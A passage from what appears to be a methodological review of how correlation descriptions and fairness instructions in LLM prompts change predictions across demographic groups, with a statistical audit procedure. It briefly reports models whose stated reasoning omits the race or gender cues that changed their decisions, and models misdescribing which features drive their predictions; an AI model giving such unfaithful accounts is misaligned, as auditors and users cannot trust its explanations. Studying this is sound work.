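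Using the Adult dataset would also solve the problem of small groups. It contains roughly 1,800 women with high incomes, so one changed prediction would move their true positive rate by less than 0.001, compared with 0.33 in a group of three. More recent census records would reduce the risk that the model has memorised the answers.

A new study that fine-tunes a model should train it once and test that same model on every prompt, because two training runs can produce different gaps even when the prompts are identical. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they trained the larger model once and added the cue only during testing, or retrained it with the cue.

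## Can a fairness instruction offset a described correlation?

People who want the accuracy gained from describing a correlation, but not a wider gap between groups, could add a fairness instruction to the same prompt. The instruction would fully offset the description's effect on the gap if the gap were the same with both in the prompt as with neither.

No published study seems to have compared the effect of fairness instructions with and without a described correlation in the prompt. Cherepanova and colleagues came closest by testing fairness instructions alongside written statements of how features relate to outcomes, but they never removed those statements. The other main experiments on fairness instructions used prompts that did not describe correlations, so they provide only indirect evidence.

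### Why one record is not enough

Some fairness instructions apply to one person at a time. A model can follow "ignore sex" by giving a woman the answer it would give a man with the same record. An instruction to select women and men at the same rate is harder to follow, because the prompt usually contains only one record and doesn't include either group's selection rate.

Suppose a model selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and the user wants 30 of each. Ten of the women's answers have to change from "no" to "yes", and ten of the men's from "yes" to "no". A model that receives one woman's record can't determine whether her answer should be one of the ten. It could relax its standard for every woman, but it can't determine by how much. Equal opportunity is harder still, because it depends on who will actually have the outcome, which is what the user wants the model to predict.

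Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) tested fairness requests in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, using a model that labelled online comments as toxic or harmless. Without the requests, the model flagged harmless comments as toxic 89% more often if they mentioned Muslims than if they mentioned Christians, and 48% more often if they mentioned Jewish people. The researchers then asked the model to be as fair as possible, either in general, towards religious groups, or towards one named group. It still flagged harmless comments mentioning Muslims or Jewish people about 40% more often than those mentioning Christians. When a request narrowed a gap, the model became worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

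### Searching for a sentence that works

Cherepanova and colleagues kept their feature-outcome statements fixed and added one sentence about fairness between women and men. They first wrote three versions of this sentence themselves. One told the model to ignore sex, another to select women and men at the same rate, and the third to select women slightly more often. On the Adult census data, these sentences improved parity for some of the four models, but none worked reliably for all four.

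The researchers then automated the search:

1. A model receives three earlier fairness instructions with their results. One is the instruction with the best parity so far, and the other two are random picks.
2. The model writes a new one-sentence instruction that should be very different from the earlier ones.
3. The researchers add this sentence to the prediction prompt and measure the selection rates for women and men.
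4. They repeat the process for 100 rounds.

The same language model wrote the instructions and made the predictions. This process partly avoids the problem of the single record, because the model is given the selection rates when it writes instructions, although not when it predicts. In one example of the feedback, an instruction to give females and males the positive label with equal probability led to selection rates of 23% for women and 35% for men.

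The search covered three models and four datasets: Adult, German credit, and 2018 census data from New York on income and on public health insurance. This table shows the Adult results with the description alone, then with the best instruction added. For both ratios, 1 means equality.

| Model | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.77 |
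| Mistral 7B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.78 |

Parity improved in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy never fell by more than 5 percentage points. But equalized odds sometimes got worse as parity improved, as with Llama 3 8B on Adult and Mistral 7B on German credit (0.73 to 0.68).

Small changes in wording could make a large difference. With Mixtral on Adult, asking for an equal selection rate for women and men produced a parity ratio of 0.994, while asking for an equal probability of the positive label, which means nearly the same thing, produced 0.546. The best instruction for Mistral 7B was to use features statistically independent of both income and gender, which, if followed literally, would leave the model nothing to predict income from.

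Some successful sentences called for unequal treatment. The best one for Llama 3 8B on German credit was an instruction to approve women at a rate at least 10% higher than for men with the same types of job. In a US loan prompt, this instruction would make sex an explicit factor in the decision.

The reported gains are probably overstated. The researchers checked accuracy on a separate set of 50 labelled examples, but chose the sentences using parity on the test set. If a third of the 1,000 people in the Adult test were women, a parity ratio based on selection rates of 23% and 35% would have a margin of error of about 0.15. The best of 100 sentences may therefore have scored well partly by luck.

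Without a run that omits the description, the figures also don't show whether the description widened or narrowed the gap between groups. If Llama 3 8B's parity ratio would have been 0.95 with neither sentence, the description lowered it to 0.78 and the instruction almost restored it. If the ratio would have been 0.60, the description raised it to 0.78 and the instruction raised it further.

Labelled examples worked better than an instruction for Mistral 7B on the Adult dataset. For each person, the researchers added examples of similar people of the same sex to the prompt. They labelled these examples with the model's own earlier predictions and varied the share of positive labels. The best mix raised the parity ratio from 0.36 to 0.93, with an accuracy of 0.80.

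### Showing the model a batch of people

Another approach is to show the model several people at once, so that it can compare the groups. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this with larger models, giving them 40 people at a time. The models revised their answers if the selection rates of women and men differed by more than 15 points. Claude Sonnet's parity ratio on Adult rose from 0.50 to 0.98, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On the health insurance data, the revisions made parity slightly worse. The researchers warn that similar people may get different answers, since the model changes some answers only to balance the batch.

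Chhikara and colleagues developed the idea further in a 2026 version of their paper, with a method called FABLE. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small on Adult, COMPAS and law school admissions. Each prompt contained 12 people and a definition of fairness, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Some prompts also included labelled examples, but the instructions described no correlations. Because a model may favour people at certain positions in a list, FABLE shuffles each batch five times and uses the majority answer for each person.

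The group fairness score is the share of batches in which the two groups' selection rates differ by at most 0.2. With six people per group, the groups can differ by at most one "yes". Adding a definition of group fairness raised the score in all 72 comparisons. Without labelled examples, the average rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on Adult, from 0.46 to 0.56 on COMPAS and from 0.46 to 0.54 on law school admissions.

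The number of gains makes them look more impressive than they are. A model that tossed a fair coin for each person would score 0.61, about as high as the real models scored with a fairness definition. The real models' accuracy also moved towards the coin's 50%. It fell in all 72 comparisons, and in prompts without examples the average dropped from 68% to about 58%.

A model could also raise its fairness score by answering "no" for nearly everyone. With a group fairness definition, Mistral had the highest average fairness score on Adult, at 0.79, but its accuracy was 56% and its F1 score was 0.28. These figures imply that it answered "yes" for about one person in nine, although half the people in each batch were high earners.

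Each Adult batch contained six women and six men, and three of each were high earners. A perfect predictor would select half of each group, so the models could have achieved parity without losing accuracy. They became less accurate because they changed answers that had been correct.

Real populations rarely have such equal base rates. Among 100 men and 100 women with the Adult base rates of about 31% and 11%, a predictor would have to give at least 20 wrong answers to select both groups at the same rate. In random batches of six men and six women, a perfect predictor would pass FABLE's test only about 57% of the time. Nobody could build balanced batches of real applicants, because that requires knowing their outcomes in advance.

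A prompt that accurately stated Adult's base rates would be wrong about every FABLE batch, because each batch is balanced to have a 50% rate for both groups. FABLE's results therefore can't show how a fairness instruction would interact with an accurate group rate.

The models followed instructions about individuals much more closely. To test these instructions, each prompt contained two versions of one person's record, which differed only in the person's group or in whether the record included it. The score for giving both versions the same answer improved in 34 of 36 comparisons, often to a perfect 1, and accuracy barely changed on average. But a model that sees both versions together can get a perfect score by repeating its answer, and a lender's prompt would normally contain only one version.

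### Loan and job applications

A simple instruction can sometimes reduce disparities when a model judges one application at a time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications, setting the applicant's race to Black or white and the credit score to one of three values. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. The researchers then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. This eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap by 60%.

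In this experiment too, the effect depended on how the instruction was worded. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues also told the model to comply with fair lending laws, which removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

The prompts in this test stated the applicant's race, so the information to disregard was explicit. Gaps were smaller when only a name or a city suggested race. Applicants with distinctively Black names, for example, had an approval rate 1.3 points lower and interest rates 0.10 points higher. The researchers did not test the instruction on those applications, so its effect when race is only suggested is unknown.

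Even when a model treats identical applications equally, its average recommendations can differ between groups. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores, Bowen and colleagues found that the model recommended rates about 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers even when the prompt did not mention race. Most of this gap disappeared after they accounted for credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the property's value. A description that led the model to give these features more weight could widen the gap.

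Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names that suggested race and gender. In simple prompts, four anti-bias instructions kept the average race and gender gaps close to zero. But they found that such instructions can fail when the prompt also includes a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

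When the prompt included details from Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps favoured Black candidates, the opposite of what the mortgage audit found. Where gender gaps appeared, they favoured women.

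The effect of the added context depended on the rest of the prompt. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when they could accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers removed language about diversity from Meta's text, so that language does not seem to explain them. The models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signs of race or gender changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

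Adding a company profile can undo an instruction that worked in a shorter prompt. A company profile is not a correlation description, but an instruction that works with one description may similarly fail with another. Proxies may also be harder to disregard than an explicit statement of race, which could explain why fairness instructions did not work reliably in the neighbourhood audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

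### Whether "ignore sex" reaches marriage

The Adult description links marriage, but not sex, to high income. Removing sex from the proxy formula left the extra gap from marriage, 0.045 in the earlier example, unchanged. An instruction to ignore sex could also leave the extra gap in place. To cancel it without reducing the weight on marriage, the model could add 0.045 to every woman's score, but that would violate the instruction by using sex.

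FABLE's test of individual fairness would not detect this problem. It compares a married woman with an otherwise identical married man, and the extra weight on marriage would help them equally.

A model told to ignore sex may also behave differently from one that is never told the person's sex. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 gave when the prompt stated race and gender with the answers they gave when it left both out.

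Telling the models to ignore race and gender only partly reduced their preferences for some groups. It also moved their answers further from the ones they gave when race and gender were left out. The average distance in log-odds, where 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, grew from 1.34 to 2.49 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 4.64 for GPT-4.1. Both models were also more likely to answer "yes" than when race and gender were left out. An instruction to ignore sex could therefore change how strict a model is, which can itself change the gap between groups.

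When the prompt included the original scenario followed by a copy without race or gender, the researchers no longer detected a systematic preference for any group. But the individual answers were even further from those the models gave when the prompt never included race or gender, so a user who wants those answers has to leave that information out.

Naming the proxy might work better than naming sex. The best instruction that Cherepanova and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B on Adult was to balance selection rates for women and men "across different marital statuses", which produced a parity ratio of 0.999. A similar instruction about education levels produced 0.673, which is worse than the 0.78 without an instruction.

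Equal rates for women and men within each marital status would not normally produce equal rates overall, because about 61% of the men and 15% of the women are married. If the model selected 50% of married people and 10% of unmarried people, regardless of sex, it would select 34% of men and 16% of women, a parity ratio of 0.47. Unless the model almost entirely stopped favouring married people, it did not follow the first sentence literally. The result therefore does not show that the sentence cancelled the description's emphasis on marriage.

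### Changing the description or the predictions

Deleting the description is the surest way to remove its effect, but doing so would also remove any accuracy it added. Any gap that comes from the model itself, like the one GPT-3.5 produced without a description, would remain.

Rewriting the description could keep more of the information. A user could drop the phrase about marriage but keep those about education and working hours. If the record still showed marital status, though, the model could rely on associations with marriage that it learned in training. The user could instead replace "high earners tend to be married" with the fact that 45% of married people in the data have high incomes, but a model might still give marriage too much weight. No published study seems to have tested either change.

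Correcting the predictions afterwards, known as post-processing, can reduce a gap whatever its cause. In the earlier example, the user could rank the women and the men separately by the model's scores and select the top 30 from each group. Demographic parity depends only on selection rates, so the user doesn't need to know anyone's actual outcome. Correcting for equal opportunity requires known outcomes, at least for the people used to set the cut-offs.

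In the toxic comment experiment, Atwood and colleagues trained a small model to adjust the language model's predictions. This narrowed the gaps without a severe loss of accuracy. Unlike a sentence in a prompt, the method also has a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

Separate cut-offs require knowing each person's group. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, propose a method for cases where the user does not have this information. It also works with commercial models whose internal workings are hidden:

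1. Ask the language model how likely the outcome is, and how likely the person is to belong to each group if they have the outcome and if they don't.
2. Use labelled records to correct these probabilities, then train a small classifier on them to meet a chosen fairness measure.
3. For each new person, ask the same questions and let the classifier make the final prediction.

For the Adult dataset, the classifier uses only four numbers per person, one for each combination of sex and income. With fewer than 1,000 labelled records, it achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness than classifiers trained on the original table. Leaving out the group estimates usually made the results worse.

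This method may not suit people who have few or no labelled records and write correlation descriptions for that reason. It also estimates each person's sex or race and uses that estimate in the decision. A lender that did this could face the same legal questions about explicit use of sex or race as one that put group rates in its prompt.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the language model's internal processing by finding patterns of activity associated with race and gender and shifting them to a neutral midpoint. This kept the hiring gaps below 2.5 points, even when only a college affiliation suggested race. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models can't apply it. They did not test whether it would stop a model from giving too much weight to a proxy such as marriage.

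Users can also combine a fairness instruction with post-processing, which Xian and colleagues suggest using to correct any gap that remains. But a new description could change the model's scores, so the user would need to recheck the correction and possibly refit it.

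## How to test whether a description changes predictions across groups

A description's effect in a particular prompt can't be determined from published studies, because it may depend on the model, the wording and the people. Anyone who can run the prompt can measure the effect directly. The test requires the exact prompt and model that will make the predictions, and a few hundred records with known outcomes from each group.

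Much of the method comes from recent audits of group bias in language models. These audits varied names, group labels or response formats rather than descriptions of correlations, so they are useful for deciding how to measure the effect of a description but not for predicting its size.

### The prompts to compare

A full test has five steps:

1. Divide the records into two parts. Use one part to write the descriptions and the other to test them, so that the descriptions contain nothing about the people in the test.
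2. Write several versions of the description, including an irrelevant text of the same length.
3. Prepare three forms of each record: one that shows the person's group, one that omits it, and one that replaces it with another group.
4. Run every version of the description with every form of the record, on the same people and the same model. Send one record per request, so that the model never sees two forms of the same person together.
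5. Save each answer and, if the provider makes it available, the probability of a "yes".

For income prediction with the Adult census records, the versions could look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| No description | (nothing) |
| Feature-outcome statement | In these data, high earners tend to be married. |
| Group-outcome statement | In these data, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. |
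| Flipped description | In these data, high earners tend to be unmarried. |
| Irrelevant text | In these data, column names tend to be short. |
| Paraphrase | High earners in these data are usually married. |

The irrelevant text has the same length and structure as the feature-outcome statement, so it shows the effect of adding a sentence regardless of its meaning. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) used a similar control when testing whether step-by-step reasoning changed a model's decisions, by also running a prompt with equally long instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. The group-outcome statement is longer, so it needs its own irrelevant text. It also needs a flipped version that swaps the two percentages.

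A test that changes a person's group should also change any other fields that reveal it. If the sex field in an Adult record changes to "male" but the relationship field still reads "wife", the contradiction may affect the model's prediction. The relationship field should read "husband" in that version, and a neutral word such as "spouse" in the version that omits sex.

Replacing only the group label measures how the model uses the label. To measure how much the model relies on proxies, the user has to replace the features linked to the group. In a test on hospital records, Wu and Xiao kept each patient's clinical fields and drew a new insurer and admission source from the values typical of similar patients in the other racial group.

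Each pair of prompts answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Feature-outcome statement and no description | The full effect of adding the statement |
| Feature-outcome statement and irrelevant text | The effect of its meaning, apart from the effect of extra text |
| Feature-outcome statement and its paraphrases | How much the effect depends on the exact wording |
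| Feature-outcome statement and flipped description | Whether the model responds to the stated direction |
| Feature-outcome statement and no description, both without the group | The effect that remains when the record doesn't state the group |
| Group-outcome statement and no description, both with the group replaced | Whether the model applies the group rate to individuals |

The flipped description is most informative when compared with a run that has no description. If the true and flipped versions both widen the gap by 5 points relative to that run, the model is probably responding to the mention of marriage rather than to the correlation described.

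The income test has ten versions of the description, including three paraphrases and a separate irrelevant text and flipped version for the group-outcome statement. Each record has three forms, so each person appears in 30 prompts. A smaller test could use no description, the description the user plans to use, and an irrelevant text. Using each of these once with the person's actual group and once with a different group takes six prompts per person.

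### Measuring the effect on groups and individuals

The main quantity is the description's effect on the gap between groups, which is the gap with the description minus the gap without it. The user calculates it from the records that show each person's real group. It includes every change the description makes to the gap, whether the model uses the group label, relies more on a proxy or becomes stricter with everyone.

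A second quantity measures whether the description changes how the model treats two people who differ only in their group:

replacement effect = log-odds of "yes" as a member of A − log-odds of "yes" as a member of B

effect on individuals = average replacement effect with the description − average without it

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 73% has log-odds of about 1. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used log-odds to measure how age, race and gender affected a model's answers in 70 kinds of decision. Averaging the differences in log-odds gave very similar estimates to a detailed statistical model.

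Measuring log-odds can reveal an effect that rarely changes the model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, because the model was usually too certain for a shift of 0.5 to change its answer.

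If a provider does not release these probabilities, the user can run each prompt several times and compare the share of "yes" answers. These shares are easier to analyse in percentage points, because a share of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

The gap between groups can change while the effect on individuals stays at zero. In the earlier example, extra weight on marriage widened the gap in selection rates from 0 to 45 points, although the model did not use the group itself. A lender that ran only the replacement test would have missed the whole gap.

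Conversely, a description could lead the model to favour men over women with identical records but leave the gap in selection rates unchanged, because nobody was close enough to the cut-off for the decision to change.

### A worked example

Suppose a test includes 500 people from each group and produces these results:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the description | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) | 10 points |
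| With the description | 190 (38%) | 100 (20%) | 18 points |

The description widened the gap by 8 points. A different sample of people would have given a somewhat different result, and the standard error estimates how much. For a selection rate r among n people, the variance is r(1 − r) / n. If the four rates were independent, their variances would add up:

standard error = √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 500] = 0.039

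95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 3.9 = 0.3 to 15.7 points

The confidence interval for this result barely excludes zero, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. If the true effect were 8 points, a test this imprecise would detect it only about half the time.

But the rates are not independent, because the same people appear in both conditions. Only people whose answer changes contribute to the effect, so a more precise analysis counts them:

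variance of a group's change = [share whose answer changed − (change in selection rate)²] / n

Adding the two groups' variances and taking the square root gives the standard error. The same 8-point effect can then be much more or less certain:

| | Few answers change | Many answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, "no" to "yes" | 45 | 120 |
| Group A, "yes" to "no" | 5 | 80 |
| Group B, "no" to "yes" | 5 | 80 |
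| Group B, "yes" to "no" | 5 | 80 |
| Standard error | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 95% interval | 5.0 to 11.0 | 0.6 to 15.4 |

The paired analysis makes the interval less than half as wide if only 60 of the 1,000 answers change, but it hardly helps if 360 change. That many changes in both directions would suggest that the model's answers are unstable, in which case averaging several runs should make the estimate more precise.

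Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used paired analysis in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and white Americans in the other. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 1,396 pairs. It chose the white applicant in 953 of them and the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a narrow 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43.

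In the worked example, group B's unchanged rate is also evidence of how the description affected predictions. Suppose 300 people in group A and 75 in group B are married, and the description helps married people equally in both groups. If all 40 of the additional people selected in A are married, we would expect about 10 more in B, which would raise its rate from 20% to 22%. The rate may have stayed at 20% because a smaller share of married people were near the cut-off in B than in A, because the model applied the description differently to the two groups, or by chance. The replacement test would help distinguish these explanations.

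### Repeated runs and many comparisons

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it. In one experiment, Wu and Xiao pooled two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra because single runs varied so much.

Repeated runs do not add people to the sample. Five runs on 1,000 people produce 5,000 answers, but treating these as answers from 5,000 independent people would make the interval much too narrow. Averaging each person's answers across runs and analysing the 1,000 averages avoids this error, but it can't make up for testing too few people, which was the problem in the housing audit.

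A bootstrap handles both paired answers and repeated runs without a special formula:

1. Draw 500 people at random from each group's 500, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Keep all of a person's answers together, from every prompt and run.
3. Recalculate the effect on the gap.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Records that share a source of variation should also be resampled together. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of applications for each job posting, so they resampled whole postings.

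A test with many prompts and fairness measures will produce some apparently significant results by chance. With 60 comparisons and no real effects, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold. The best protection is to choose one main comparison before running the test, such as the effect of the planned description on the gap in selection rates.

For the remaining comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 14 models, Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.36%, and two models' racial gaps were no longer significant. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

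Reporting only the largest difference among more than two groups can also exaggerate disparity. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues inferred a substantial disparity because the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random values is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, assuming the values follow a normal distribution. Most of the apparent disparity would therefore have been there even if the model had treated every group alike.

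A fair test compares the spread in scores across six groups with the spread across six runs for the same group. Another option is to shuffle the group labels many times among otherwise identical records and count how often the differences between the groups' average scores are at least as large as with the real labels.

### Comparing the effect with neutral rewording

Even a statistically clear change in predictions may have little to do with what a description means. Yang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender should not have affected the answer. Changing the gender changed 14.9% of the answers. Rewording one sentence, with a similar number of words changed, changed 14.1%, and the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, so gender had a small but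 detectable effect beyond that of rewording.

They then used the same baseline to re-examine an earlier study of medical triage. Only five of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of neutral rewording, and none of the five involved gender. All five came from the smaller of two models, after a rewrite that made the patient's language more expressive.

Repeating an unchanged prompt is not an adequate substitute for comparing it with a neutral paraphrase. In 14 of 24 comparisons, changing the patient's gender or writing style had a larger effect than the model's variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was not clearly larger than that of a neutral paraphrase.

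The irrelevant text used for comparison also has to be as long as the correlation description. On one triage question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. Comparing a long description with a short irrelevant sentence would therefore make the description's effect look too large.

These results do not rule out an effect of gender. The triage study had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline rate of changed answers and make an effect of gender harder to detect. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. If rewording changes 7% of women's answers from "no" to "yes" and another 7% from "yes" to "no", their selection rate stays the same. If a description changes 14% of their answers from "yes" to "no", the same number of answers change, but the selection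 rate falls by 14 percentage points.

The user should therefore compare how much the planned description changes the gap with how much irrelevant texts change it. If the description widens the gap by 8 points and five irrelevant texts change it by between −2 and 2 points, the description's meaning probably matters. If the irrelevant texts change the gap by between −7 and 9 points, an effect of 8 points is unremarkable, even if its 95% interval excludes zero. Several paraphrases of the description should also produce similar effects, or the result may depend on one choice of words.

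### How the prompt conveys a person's group

A record can state a person's race directly, or include a name or writing style that suggests it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law. The requests conveyed the user's race or gender through a name, an earlier conversation, an explicit label or, for race only, dialect.

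The direction of the gap often depended on the signal. At least two signals gave clearly opposite results in eight of nine combinations of model and task for race, and in eight of nine for gender. A test with only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals on the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These percentages are not error rates in the usual sense, because the majority is not necessarily right and some of the gaps were close to zero.

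One reason for the disagreement is that models often failed to infer race from the less direct signals. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99% of prompts with an explicit label, but in 9% to 36% of those with a name typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names. With earlier conversations alone, it did so less than 2% of the time. Writing a request in African American English also changes its grammar and vocabulary, and models responded to those changes even when they did not identify the user as Black.

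A model can apply a group-outcome statement, such as a sentence about Black applicants, to a person only if something in the prompt links that person to the group. The statement might therefore have a large effect when the record has a race field and almost none when it has only a name, although none of these studies tested this. Users should test each signal that real records contain and report the results separately.

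### How the response format affects the result

How a model treats different groups may depend on whether it rates people one at a time or ranks them. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for financial help, with names that suggested race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than white applicants. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower.

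The models also divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests were identical except for the names, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the applicants' situations also differed, which made the test less obvious, the average gap between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. A user who puts two versions of one person in the same prompt could therefore find no gap, even if the model treats them differently in separate prompts.

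However, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did not find the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending or medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is stronger in hiring than in lending and triage. In hiring, their data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian applicants. Their tests in lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a penalty that large. The models could also give applicants equal ranks, which may have removed a difference that would have appeared if ties were not allowed. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's original requests, the effects were in the same directions as Lukk's,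 but both estimates were consistent with zero.

The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups, though the data were insufficient to establish that the position effect was larger. If a test lists one group first more often, the user could easily mistake the position effect for group bias. When a prompt contains more than one person, the user should run every order or balance the positions across groups.

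Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in one of their own tests. When they reworded the instruction, applications with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for those with white names. The original instruction had produced almost equal ratings. But they had accidentally put the Black names on weaker applications in the reworded test, and the difference disappeared when each group had the same mix of applications. A test of two descriptions can have the same error if it pairs each description with different people.

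The test's results are more relevant to decisions if it uses the same response format as the real system, because a description may affect a 1-to-5 rating differently from a yes-or-no answer.

### Why asking the model is not enough

A model's account of its own predictions can be wrong, so asking it which features it used is not a reliable substitute for testing, though it would take much less work. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested such accounts with four small open models and three financial tasks, including loan repayment. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact on the prediction.

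The researchers compared these answers with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. SHAP repeatedly replaces parts of a record and measures how the model's prediction changes. For each feature, they then checked whether higher values tended to raise the prediction, lower it or do neither.

The models' answers matched the measured direction for an average of 25% to 50% of features, depending on the model. Random guessing would match 33%. Asking for a short explanation as well raised the range to between 29% and 57%. The models often gave the wrong direction even for the features that most influenced their predictions.

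The question may have caused part of the mismatch, because a model could call a feature's impact on the task "positive" if the feature is useful, even when higher values make the outcome less likely. The models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports a similar but smaller mismatch in newer models. Models such as GPT-5-mini were asked to choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and efficacy, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A simple regression fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones, but the attribute the model named was the most influential one in the regression only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches could be due to errors in the regression.

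*Self-Interpretability* argues that models can describe the processes behind their decisions. In this 2025 study, researchers trained models to give chosen weights to different attributes, then asked them to report the weights. To check the reports, the researchers had to estimate the real weights from thousands of choices. A user who wants to rely on a model's explanation would need to run a similar check.

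To see what a description changed, the user can also fit one regression to the model's answers without the description and another to its answers with it, using the same records and features. The difference between the two coefficients for marriage estimates how much the description changed the model's weight on marriage. If this weight rises while the replacement effect stays the same, the description probably widened the gap through marriage rather than through the sex field.

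### What to report

A useful report includes the full prompt, with every version of the description, the serialization and an example record. It also gives the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs and any missing or unusable answers. Researchers have to repeat the test when the model changes. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured applicants with white names, while the models released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favoured applicants with Black names by up to 3 points.

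Evaluators should report selection rate, accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate for each group, with and without the description, because overall accuracy can rise while one group's accuracy falls. Error rates also help explain a wider gap in selection rates. In the worked example, the model selected 40 more people from group A after the user added the description. If 36 of them had the outcome, the description mostly corrected earlier mistakes, whereas if only 10 did, it mostly introduced new ones.

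If the test finds no effect, the interval shows how large an effect the test could have missed. A result of 0 ± 8 points does not show that a description is harmless. The user can also check the analysis by adding a known gap to the model's saved answers. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings, they recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

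The report should also compare the model's reliance on group with what the data support. Wu and Xiao did this with a regression fitted to the same labelled examples that the model received. For a written description, the user can fit a simple statistical model to separate records with the same features, then make the same replacements in both models:

excess reliance = language model's replacement effect − reference model's replacement effect

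Both effects have to be in the same units, such as percentage points. Suppose the reference model supports a 13-point difference between two otherwise identical applicants from groups A and B, as in world one. The language model's predictions differ by 5 points without a group-outcome statement and by 20 points with it. The statement increased the model's reliance on group by 15 points, from 8 points too little to 7 points too much. Its predictions are about as far from the evidence as before, but the error now favours group A instead of group B.
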